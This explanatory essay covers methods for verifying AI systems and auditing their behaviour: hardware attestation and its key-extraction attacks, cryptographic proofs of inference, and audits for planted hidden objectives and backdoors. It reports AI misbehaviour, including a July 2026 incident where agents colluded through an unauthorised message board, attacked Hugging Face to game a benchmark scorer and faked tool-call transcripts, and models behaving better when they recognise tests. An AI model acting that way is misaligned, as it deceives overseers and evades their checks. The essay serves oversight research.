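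This would stop a developer from meeting the requirement with a guardrail that blocks almost nothing, and reviewers might find bugs in the wrapper. Someone would have to keep the list of approved measurements up to date, because every correction to a guardrail changes its hash. But approval doesn't make a guardrail more accurate, and a developer can study an approved one as easily as any other. Approval also brings back some of the dependence on outside judgement that the system was supposed to remove, although many people could take part in the judging and check each other's tests.

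Jin and colleagues also recommend restricting the developer's contribution to prompts, which are text and cannot run as programs. If the private agent could run arbitrary commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail while the measurement stayed correct, because the measurement covers only the wrapper. The wrapper's tools would have to be safe as well, since an agent like OpenClaw can act through them. *ClawGuard*, Jin's post on Sahara AI's website, calls the system a research prototype, makes its assurance conditional on "no arbitrary command execution" inside the TEE, and lists stronger constraints on execution as future work. Even if private code were banned completely, the developer could still write misleading instructions.

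### Receipts for single answers

A user who deals with many services would need a common format for evidence of this kind. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes one for a single answer from a model running in a TEE. The proposal is an Internet-Draft dated 5 July 2026, a work in progress that expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

A receipt contains hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the hardware attestation, along with the software measurements and details such as the time. The program in the TEE signs the receipt with its own key, and the hardware attestation covers that key, so the hardware doesn't have to sign every answer, unlike in proof-of-guardrail. But the attestation usually dates from when the program started, so it doesn't establish when a particular answer was produced. A user who sends a nonce with the request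 can tell that the receipt is new, but an auditor who sees the receipt later cannot.

Tsyrulnikov separates the claims that others can check from those that rest only on the program's signature. Someone who has the request and response can recompute their hashes and compare the model's hash with a known value, but can't check the stated model name or time this way. Matching hashes also don't prove that the model produced that response to that request, so the user still needs grounds to trust the program that filled in the receipt. The model's hash identifies the stored files, but the program may round or otherwise change their contents before running the model.

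The format would not close the gaps in proof-of-guardrail. It has no field for a guardrail, so a verifier could identify one only through the measurement of the software containing it. A wrapper that calls an outside model has no weights to hash, so it could at most repeat a value the provider supplied. On a machine with a confidential GPU, the receipt covers only the CPU's attestation. The existing implementation is a demonstration and can trace a receipt all the way back to the hardware only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

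Other authors are proposing their own formats. *AI Attestation Receipts*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, refers to one draft for signed records of agents' actions and another for signed access decisions between machines.

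## What a hardware attestation depends on: signing keys, physical custody and the alternatives

A verifier accepts an attested audit score, a proof-of-guardrail or an AIR receipt because certificates link the signature to a chip manufacturer or cloud company. Anyone else who can sign with the same key can report any measurement, without running the program or owning the chip. The evidence is therefore reliable only if the manufacturer kept the key secret when it made the chip and nobody has extracted it since.

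NVIDIA burns an identity key into each H100 during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. NVIDIA has published few details of the design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces much of it together from patents and from the messages that NVIDIA's software exchanges with the chip. A customer can't confirm that NVIDIA kept no copy of a key. The GPU also needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the Intel or AMD processor that controls it, and anyone who breaks into that TEE undermines the GPU's protection as well.

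### Attestation keys from fully updated machines

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that obtained attestation keys from Intel server processors (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). It required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Intel's system rated the attacked machines "UpToDate", so a verifier would have found nothing wrong with them. With an extracted key, the researchers could sign a report about any program, on any machine, without using a TEE.

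The researchers then tried this on software that people use. One target was dstack, a toolkit for running applications in Intel's TDX. They ran a notebook service and a front end for a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation because the researchers presented an attestation from a different computer as their own. PAL\*M also combines TDX with an H100, and its designers exclude physical attacks, so an operator with an extracted Intel key could probably sign an evaluation report with any score.

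Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In a reply to two earlier attacks, Intel explained that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It had published these limits in 2021. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption in current processors.

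Manufacturers sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access, and AMD released updates for it as an extra layer of defence. But a newer attack suggests that the underlying weakness remains. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device with $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. Once it is installed, the attacker needs only software. On Intel TDX, the researchers made their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's technology is more limited, and that both companies again regard the attack as outside their threat models.

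These threat models fit a company that rents a server and worries about the provider's administrators or other customers. It can rely on the provider's guards and locked cages to keep intruders away from the hardware. In AI oversight, however, the party under inspection often owns the building. A developer that wants to overstate its safety results, or a state that wants to hide a training run, already has the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models, and the equipment for an attack costs less than one data-centre GPU. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" under an international treaty.

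### Forged reports without physical access

Manufacturers aim to protect against software attacks, but these occur too. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) broke SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for running virtual machines as TEEs, without touching the hardware. Their attacker controls the motherboard firmware and the software that manages the virtual machines, and AMD tells customers they don't have to trust either. The researchers could read and change a victim's memory and forge attestation reports.

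They told AMD in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), it released fixes for four series of server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. The bulletin lists the lowest firmware value a verifier should accept for each series. A verifier that applies the list will reject reports from unpatched machines. Reports that an auditor collected from these machines before the fix remain doubtful, because a forged report would have looked the same.

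*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) soon described a second flaw in the same AMD technology. Schlüter and Shinde were also on the team that reported the first. The researchers informed AMD in September 2025 and went public on 12 May 2026. AMD accepted that this flaw was in scope and issued an advisory.

### Custody, lists of machines, several makers and revocation

One remedy is to control who can touch the machines. An inspector could seal the servers, watch them with cameras, or require that they be kept in a building run by a third party. An extracted key stays useful after the attacker has removed the equipment, so an inspector who opens a server and finds nothing unusual learns little about what happened to it earlier. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list supply-chain tampering and government-compelled access among the ways in. Custody would therefore have to run without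 a gap from the factory to the last report anyone relies on.

Relying parties can also restrict which machines they accept. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a TEE is in a known cloud facility, or are adopting lists of approved processors. Intel suggests that owners show which platform certificates they hold, so that others can judge how well the machines are protected. A list would stop someone from posing as a large cloud company with a key extracted from a second-hand server, but it would not stop the owner of a listed server from extracting that server's key. Such a list therefore helps a bank that trusts Amazon to secure its data centres a lot, but it gives almost nothing to a regulator who doubts the owner, unless somebody else guards the building.

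Tying a connection to one particular machine is hard, even with genuine hardware at both ends. In the basic protocol, the TEE puts a key for the encrypted connection into its signed report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways to bind a report to a connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The protocol checks which software is running but not where, so enforcing a list of approved sites requires a separate check of the machine's identity.

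A third proposal would require signatures from several manufacturers. Gloria Z thinks that depending only on companies from one country would probably be unacceptable under a treaty, since a government might pressure them to add a back door or certify a false key. If an Intel machine and an AMD machine both had to sign the same result, one corrupt manufacturer could not forge it alone. This works less well against the owner of the building, who can attack both machines. The protection also depends on tying the signatures together. The dstack applications presented signatures from both Intel and NVIDIA, but forging Intel's was enough, because nothing tied the NVIDIA report to the machine that presented it.

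Finally, verifiers can stop accepting keys or firmware versions that are no longer safe. This suits flaws such as Fabricked, where an update exists and the signed report contains the version number. AMD's chips derive their signing keys partly from the firmware version, so that old firmware cannot sign reports as a newer version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root seed behind those keys. Someone with the seed could compute the key for a current version and pass a check for current firmware.

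Revoking a key after a physical attack requires somebody to know that it leaked, and nobody can tell this from the reports. A manufacturer could instead revoke every key on the affected processor models. Chuang and colleagues say that their results affect nearly all server TEEs on sale at the time, so this would leave most users without attestation.

### An assessment for monitoring AI

Gloria Z wrote her assessment for a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Her assessment doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's view. It concerns an agreement between states that restricts dangerous AI development. Companies would declare what their chips do, and inspectors would have to establish that the declarations are accurate and complete and that the declared work follows the rules.

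TEEs could help with the first two tasks. A company might run all its inference through a published program that filters requests and logs each run, and let an inspector request attestations from every machine. The inspector would not need to read anybody's conversations. Many companies are already building something close to this because customers will pay for privacy.

Gaps in the declarations are harder to detect. A machine that runs an attested, compliant program can also run a second virtual machine, and the program's attestation contains no information about that virtual machine. Even a small undeclared share of capacity could matter. In a calculation she calls very rough, Gloria Z supposes that a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that its owner diverts 1 per cent of the capacity. The diverted share would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and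 reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. MIRI's proposed treaty sets its strict threshold for training at 10²⁴ operations.

She suggests combining several kinds of evidence, such as power use, network traffic, and repeated runs of declared work. An inspector might also have a GPU do a quick calculation with the weights it supposedly holds. If the GPU has to fetch them from elsewhere, the result will arrive late.

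Despite the long list of attacks, Gloria Z is fairly optimistic. She thinks years of testing and more open designs can fix most of the security problems, and points to projects such as OpenTitan that already publish designs for security chips. The problems she lists as having no settled solution include accounting for undeclared computation and relying on manufacturers to create and certify keys. Her optimism seems best founded for software flaws and hidden designs, since outsiders can find and fix problems they can see, but an open design does not by itself stop the owner of a building from physically accessing the memory of the machines inside.

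### Proving an answer with mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer or whoever guards the machine. It is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about secret inputs such as the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes in detail one recent system for proving inference, although that system does not provide this secrecy.

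The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. In Sable this is the root of a Merkle tree. The provider encodes the weights, hashes them in small groups, and repeatedly hashes the results together until a single hash is left. It can later reveal selected values with the hashes that connect them to the root, but can't replace them with others. If the model is public, anyone can recompute the root from the weights.

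The computation then has to become a set of equations between whole numbers. Many systems write these as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. Sable uses a list of equations and handles functions that don't reduce to simple arithmetic by looking up values in fixed tables. All the numbers are remainders after division by a prime p, which for Sable is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion. If p were 7, then 3 + 5 would count as equal to 1, and a provider could cheat by putting the wrong number into the next step. Sable's equations therefore include limits that keep every value too small to wrap around.

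The proof relies on random checks. Suppose a layer multiplies the input (5, 6) by a table of weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct output is (17, 39), but the provider claims (17, 40). The checker picks two random numbers, say 7 and 9, and uses them to combine the rows:

7 × (1, 2) + 9 × (3, 4) = (34, 50).

Multiplying the combined row by the input gives 34 × 5 + 50 × 6 = 470. The same combination of the claimed outputs gives 7 × 17 + 9 × 40 = 479, so the claim is false. The claim would have passed only if the second random number had been 0, which has a one in p chance of happening. The check saves no work for a single input, but the same combined row can test the layer's output for thousands of tokens.

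The sumcheck protocol, which both Sable and the older system zkLLM use, takes this further, so that the checker needs neither the weights nor the full calculation. The provider claims that a very long sum has the value v:

Σ g(b₁, …, bₙ) = v, over all choices of 0 or 1 for each bᵢ.

Here g is a polynomial that combines the layer's weights, inputs and outputs. In each of n rounds, the provider sends a short polynomial in one of the variables, and the checker tests it against the current claim and replaces that variable with a random number. After n rounds, the checker only needs the value of g at one random point, which the provider has to prove using its commitment.

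If the provider's original claim is false, it passes only if one of the random numbers happens to be a root of a certain polynomial. The chance is at most nd/N, where d is the polynomial's degree and N is how many values the random number can take. For a sum of about a trillion terms, n is 40. With d = 3 and Sable's N of about 2¹²⁴, the chance is below 2⁻¹¹⁷. Solberg gives an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the whole proof.

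No checker has to be online while the provider produces the proof, because the provider computes the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages. This keeps it from choosing numbers that suit it, and anyone can check the finished proof later. Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust the cryptography and the checking program.

### The largest models and the time per token

Until recently, proofs of this kind were far too slow for a commercial service. zkLLM, from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion weights. According to *DiFR* (2025), zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B, after 986 seconds for the commitment. A more general system from 2025 needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *DiFR* also cites an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. That estimate assumes a separate pass for every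 token and is probably too high, because one pass can check the whole reply once the model has written it.

Sable does this for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. On a single GPU, it proved a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 0.023 seconds per token. The largest model in Solberg's comparison is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve proves this model at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, or 0.009 seconds per token.

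| System | Model | Weights | Text | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | One pass | 803 s |
| DeepProve, on a CPU | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s, averaged over a batch |

The DeepProve result comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used 32 processor threads and no GPU. It illustrates that developers can't expect the new speeds from every proving tool, because those speeds come from specialised programs on fast hardware.

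Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens with Solberg's own software. At public GPU prices, it costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which seems affordable for an audit or random checks, though perhaps not for every request to a busy service. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and one processor core needs 19 seconds to check it. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Solberg recommends the system for open models and for verifiers, such as auditors, that can handle large proofs.

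FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8 megabytes. But Solberg points out that by default each proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks highest after a 1,024-token window. At 111 tokens a second, proving one new token takes roughly nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short passes as a shorter reply. A Sable proof covers the sampling and where the model stopped.

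Secrecy also has drawbacks. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches before the provider has to replace it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that removes this limit, but the design stores about 32 bytes for every weight, or about 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top-ranked token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. For two related Qwen3 models, scores on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems stay within 1.7 percentage points of the originals' scores. The proof applies to the outputs customers receive only if the provider serves the whole-number version, and safety tests of the original do not automatically apply to that version.

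### Running a sample again

An inspector who can obtain the weights, or find a second party permitted to hold them, can rerun some of the requests. The provider publishes a hash of each request and answer before learning which ones the inspector will select. If the provider cheats on a fraction q of its answers and the inspector reruns k requests chosen at random, the chance of catching none of the cheating is (1 − q)ᵏ. A provider who replaces the model for every request fails the first check, as long as the inspector can recognise a wrong answer. A provider who does this for 1 per cent of requests has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks.

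Recognising a wrong answer is the difficult part, because honest machines with the same weights can get slightly different results. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, and rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and all the text after it, so an inspector who demanded identical text would accuse honest providers.

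Statistical methods allow for this variation. In TOPLOC, which Solberg and *DiFR* both discuss, the provider records a fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs. A verifier who has the model recomputes the numbers and checks whether they are close enough to the fingerprint. This should catch a provider who saves money by using a much smaller model, whose internal numbers would be very different. A model with slightly altered weights is harder to catch, because its numbers may differ from the original's by no more than those of two honest machines differ from each other. An adversary could look for an alteration that stays within the tolerance and still changes what the model does on certain prompts. Serving a whole-number version of the model, such as Sable's, removes the need for a tolerance.

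Another approach checks a sample of the computation behind a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those on a selected path through the network, along with the weights that connect them. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The sampling method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee, since a provider who falsified only a few values could pass a single check undetected. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

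Few developers would let a foreign inspector repeat their work, because doing so can expose the whole model. Gloria Z mentions doing the repeated runs inside TEEs to keep the weights private. But if the developer hosts the machines, it could forge the result, and if the inspector hosts them, it could try to extract the weights. Guarding the site jointly would address both concerns, but neither side could leave it unattended.

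### A correct computation can give a bad answer

Suppose a provider uses a flawless proof system for Bollig's second network, which returns 0.07 for (−5, −3) instead of the larger number, −3. The provider can prove that the committed weights give 0.07 for this input, and the proof will pass every check, because it establishes only that y = f(x), not that y is the larger number.

If a language model gives a user instructions for making a poison, or recommends its developer's shares because the developer trained it to, the proof is still valid as long as the committed weights produced the answer. An honest rerun would produce the same answer. Either method would expose a provider who had secretly swapped an approved model for a worse one, but not a fault in the approved model itself.

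The input x also includes any instructions that the operator puts before the user's question. If these stay secret, the user learns only that the model gave this answer to some text that contained the question. The operator would have to publish the instructions, or commit to them and let an auditor read them.

Proofs can still make tests of behaviour more trustworthy. A developer could prove that its committed weights produced a set of answers to a benchmark, and an auditor could score those answers without relying on a TEE. For a model like Qwen2.5-32B, the 300,000-prompt audit discussed earlier, with 256 tokens per answer, would take Sable roughly 20 days on one GPU and cost about $1,200. These estimates exclude the tokens in the prompts.

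## Human auditors with access to a model's internals

A signed benchmark score or a cryptographic proof can establish which answers a model gave, but someone still has to judge what those answers show about the model. A regulator might want an outside examiner to sign the statement "this model does not secretly work against its users". That statement is about how the model tends to act in certain circumstances, some of which may not have arisen yet. The examiner would have seen only a sample of the model's behaviour and perhaps some of the numbers inside it.

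Auditors' accuracy is hard to measure on commercial models because nobody knows which flaws those models have. Researchers have therefore trained flaws into models on purpose and asked others to find them.

### Looking for a planted flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the errors. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

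Four teams examined the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying prompts meant to reveal the objective, and interpretability, which means working out what the numbers inside a network represent. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and didn't find it. This is some evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the invented documents in the training data.

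In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models, with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, giving each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and anti-confession method, 56 in total.

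The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and, in most tests, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours that the model might be hiding. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
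|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work outside the usual question-and-answer format. In text completion, for instance, the model continues raw text. These tools did better than ordinary chat only when an additional language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent, not when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

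Different tools also helped the agent find different flaws. With Petri's transcripts, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, against 17 with chat alone. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits with Petri, against 60 with chat. An auditor would probably do better with several tools than with any one.

Text completion, the best tool, succeeded in 58 per cent of audits overall, but its results varied widely with how the models had been taught. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits on the two groups taught from documents, so it must have succeeded in only about 31 per cent on those taught from conversations. Marks and colleagues had also used documents, so their model may have been one of the easier kind to audit. Nobody knows whether a flaw that arises by accident in a commercial model would be more like one taught from documents or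 one taught from conversations.

These rates also come from a test that favoured the auditor. An examiner can't sign a list of ten guesses of which one may be right. The agent knew that somebody had planted a behaviour, but the auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Since every model had a flaw, the rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound one. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable auditor might find more.

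Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw of this kind, and an auditor detects 58 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor examines a model and finds nothing, the chance that the model is flawed falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If the auditor detects only 31 per cent of flaws, it falls to about 7 per cent. The auditor could truthfully sign a description of the search and its known success rate, but not a statement that the model has no hidden objective.

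### What the internals add

In AuditBench, access to the weights helped less than good prompting, although the success of Marks and colleagues' teams suggests that it is valuable. The tools that used this access worked on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into "features", some of which a person can recognise and name. Another was an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in ordinary language. A third, steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations to push the audited model towards some kind of behaviour.

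On models taught from documents and given the weaker anti-confession training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models taught from conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion from it. Human specialists might make better use of the same tools.

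Even a skilled auditor can attest only to the effects they tested. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that becomes active when a user seems rich, and switching it off changes the model's investment advice. The auditor can then sign a statement that this feature affected the advice on the prompts tested. This is much better evidence about the cause of the behaviour than the advice alone, because the auditor intervened and saw the result change.

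One example is enough to show that a feature affects the advice, but showing that nothing else improperly affects it would require ruling out every other feature, and every way features might act together, on every prompt. A practical search covers far less. AuditBench's sparse autoencoder tool, for example, took activations from a single layer on 50 general prompts, kept the 50 most active features at each position in the text, and discarded positions where those features had no common theme. A loyalty that affects the model's answers only when the conversation turns to a particular country could easily leave no trace in this data.

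### When the model recognises the test

An auditor's tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against such conduct before acting. In later tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

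OpenAI warns that the models' improved ability to recognise tests may have affected these results. Suppose the training changed only this ability, and that o3 behaves well whenever it recognises a test and as badly as before whenever it doesn't. It would have to recognise at least 97 per cent of the tests to bring its rate down from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Recognition seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, but it could explain part of it. An auditor could sign the 0.4 per cent as a test result without knowing the rate in ordinary use.

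Auditors can look for this problem by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, for mentions of being tested. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning.

### Flaws that efficient examiners cannot find

A dishonest developer might also hide a flaw on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any examiner whose computing time is limited to a polynomial of the problem's size. A backdoor is a hidden change to a network that lets someone who knows a secret alter its output by slightly altering its input.

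The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers any network, but only when the examiner is limited to choosing inputs and seeing outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a developer can add a backdoor so that no efficient examiner will find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original.

When examiners have all the weights and the training data, the theorem covers a much smaller class of networks, those trained by a method called random Fourier features. In this method, the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only what comes after. No efficient examiner can distinguish a network with the backdoor from a clean one, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of a problem related to lattices. A similar result holds for a type of network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different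 assumption.

The theorem about examiners with full access doesn't apply to modern language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. But no one has proved that such an examiner would find every backdoor in a language model, either. The theorems also concern a developer who deliberately uses cryptographic methods to hide a flaw, and flaws from ordinary training aren't necessarily so well hidden. In AuditBench, an agent running on a small model found many flaws even in models trained not to confess them.

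The results therefore matter most when the auditor can't trust the developer, for example in inspections under a treaty. In the random Fourier features case, the developer follows the prescribed method on the correct data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. An auditor who examines only the finished weights would miss this cheating, but a hardware attestation could rule it out if it covered the whole training run and the random numbers came from a public source.

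### Six days at OpenAI

Auditors have also investigated real misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to break into software. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

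About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it.

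This finding concerns behaviour and the reasoning that accompanied it. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, the last at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. An examiner would need those answers before signing a statement about the model's dispositions.

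According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation requires full transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models involved. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. The company had withdrawn it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The investigators relied on OpenAI for their evidence, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196, some of which they already had. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95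 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

The agents had also tampered with at least 96 transcripts by faking tool calls, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. A TEE's start-up measurement would not have exposed the tampering, because the agents replaced part of the system that carries out tool calls while that system was running.

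The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

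METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what is noted in the text. They also say that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, but that they stand by their conclusions.

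### Evaluators with company laptops

A team that arrives after an incident sees what the company has collected for it. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not meet that condition. Non-profits, by contrast, would fund the work with their own money.

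In October, six METR staff members received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their remit covers risks, incidents and the company's practices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

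Donors fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It depends on the companies' goodwill for this access but has criticised them in public. For example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

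When a developer redacts an evaluator's evidence, readers can be left with little more than the evaluator's word. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of Anthropic's progress, after about 11 weeks with internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said this project was separate from the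 September pledge.

His argument is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't repeat the analysis themselves. They could ask a second evaluator with the same access to repeat it. If two groups with different funders reached the same estimate from the same data, readers would have much better grounds to believe it than if only one group had signed off on it.

### Four claims about subversion

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November 2026, with four organisations. The agreement with Apollo Research is the closest to an audit of dispositions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

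- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

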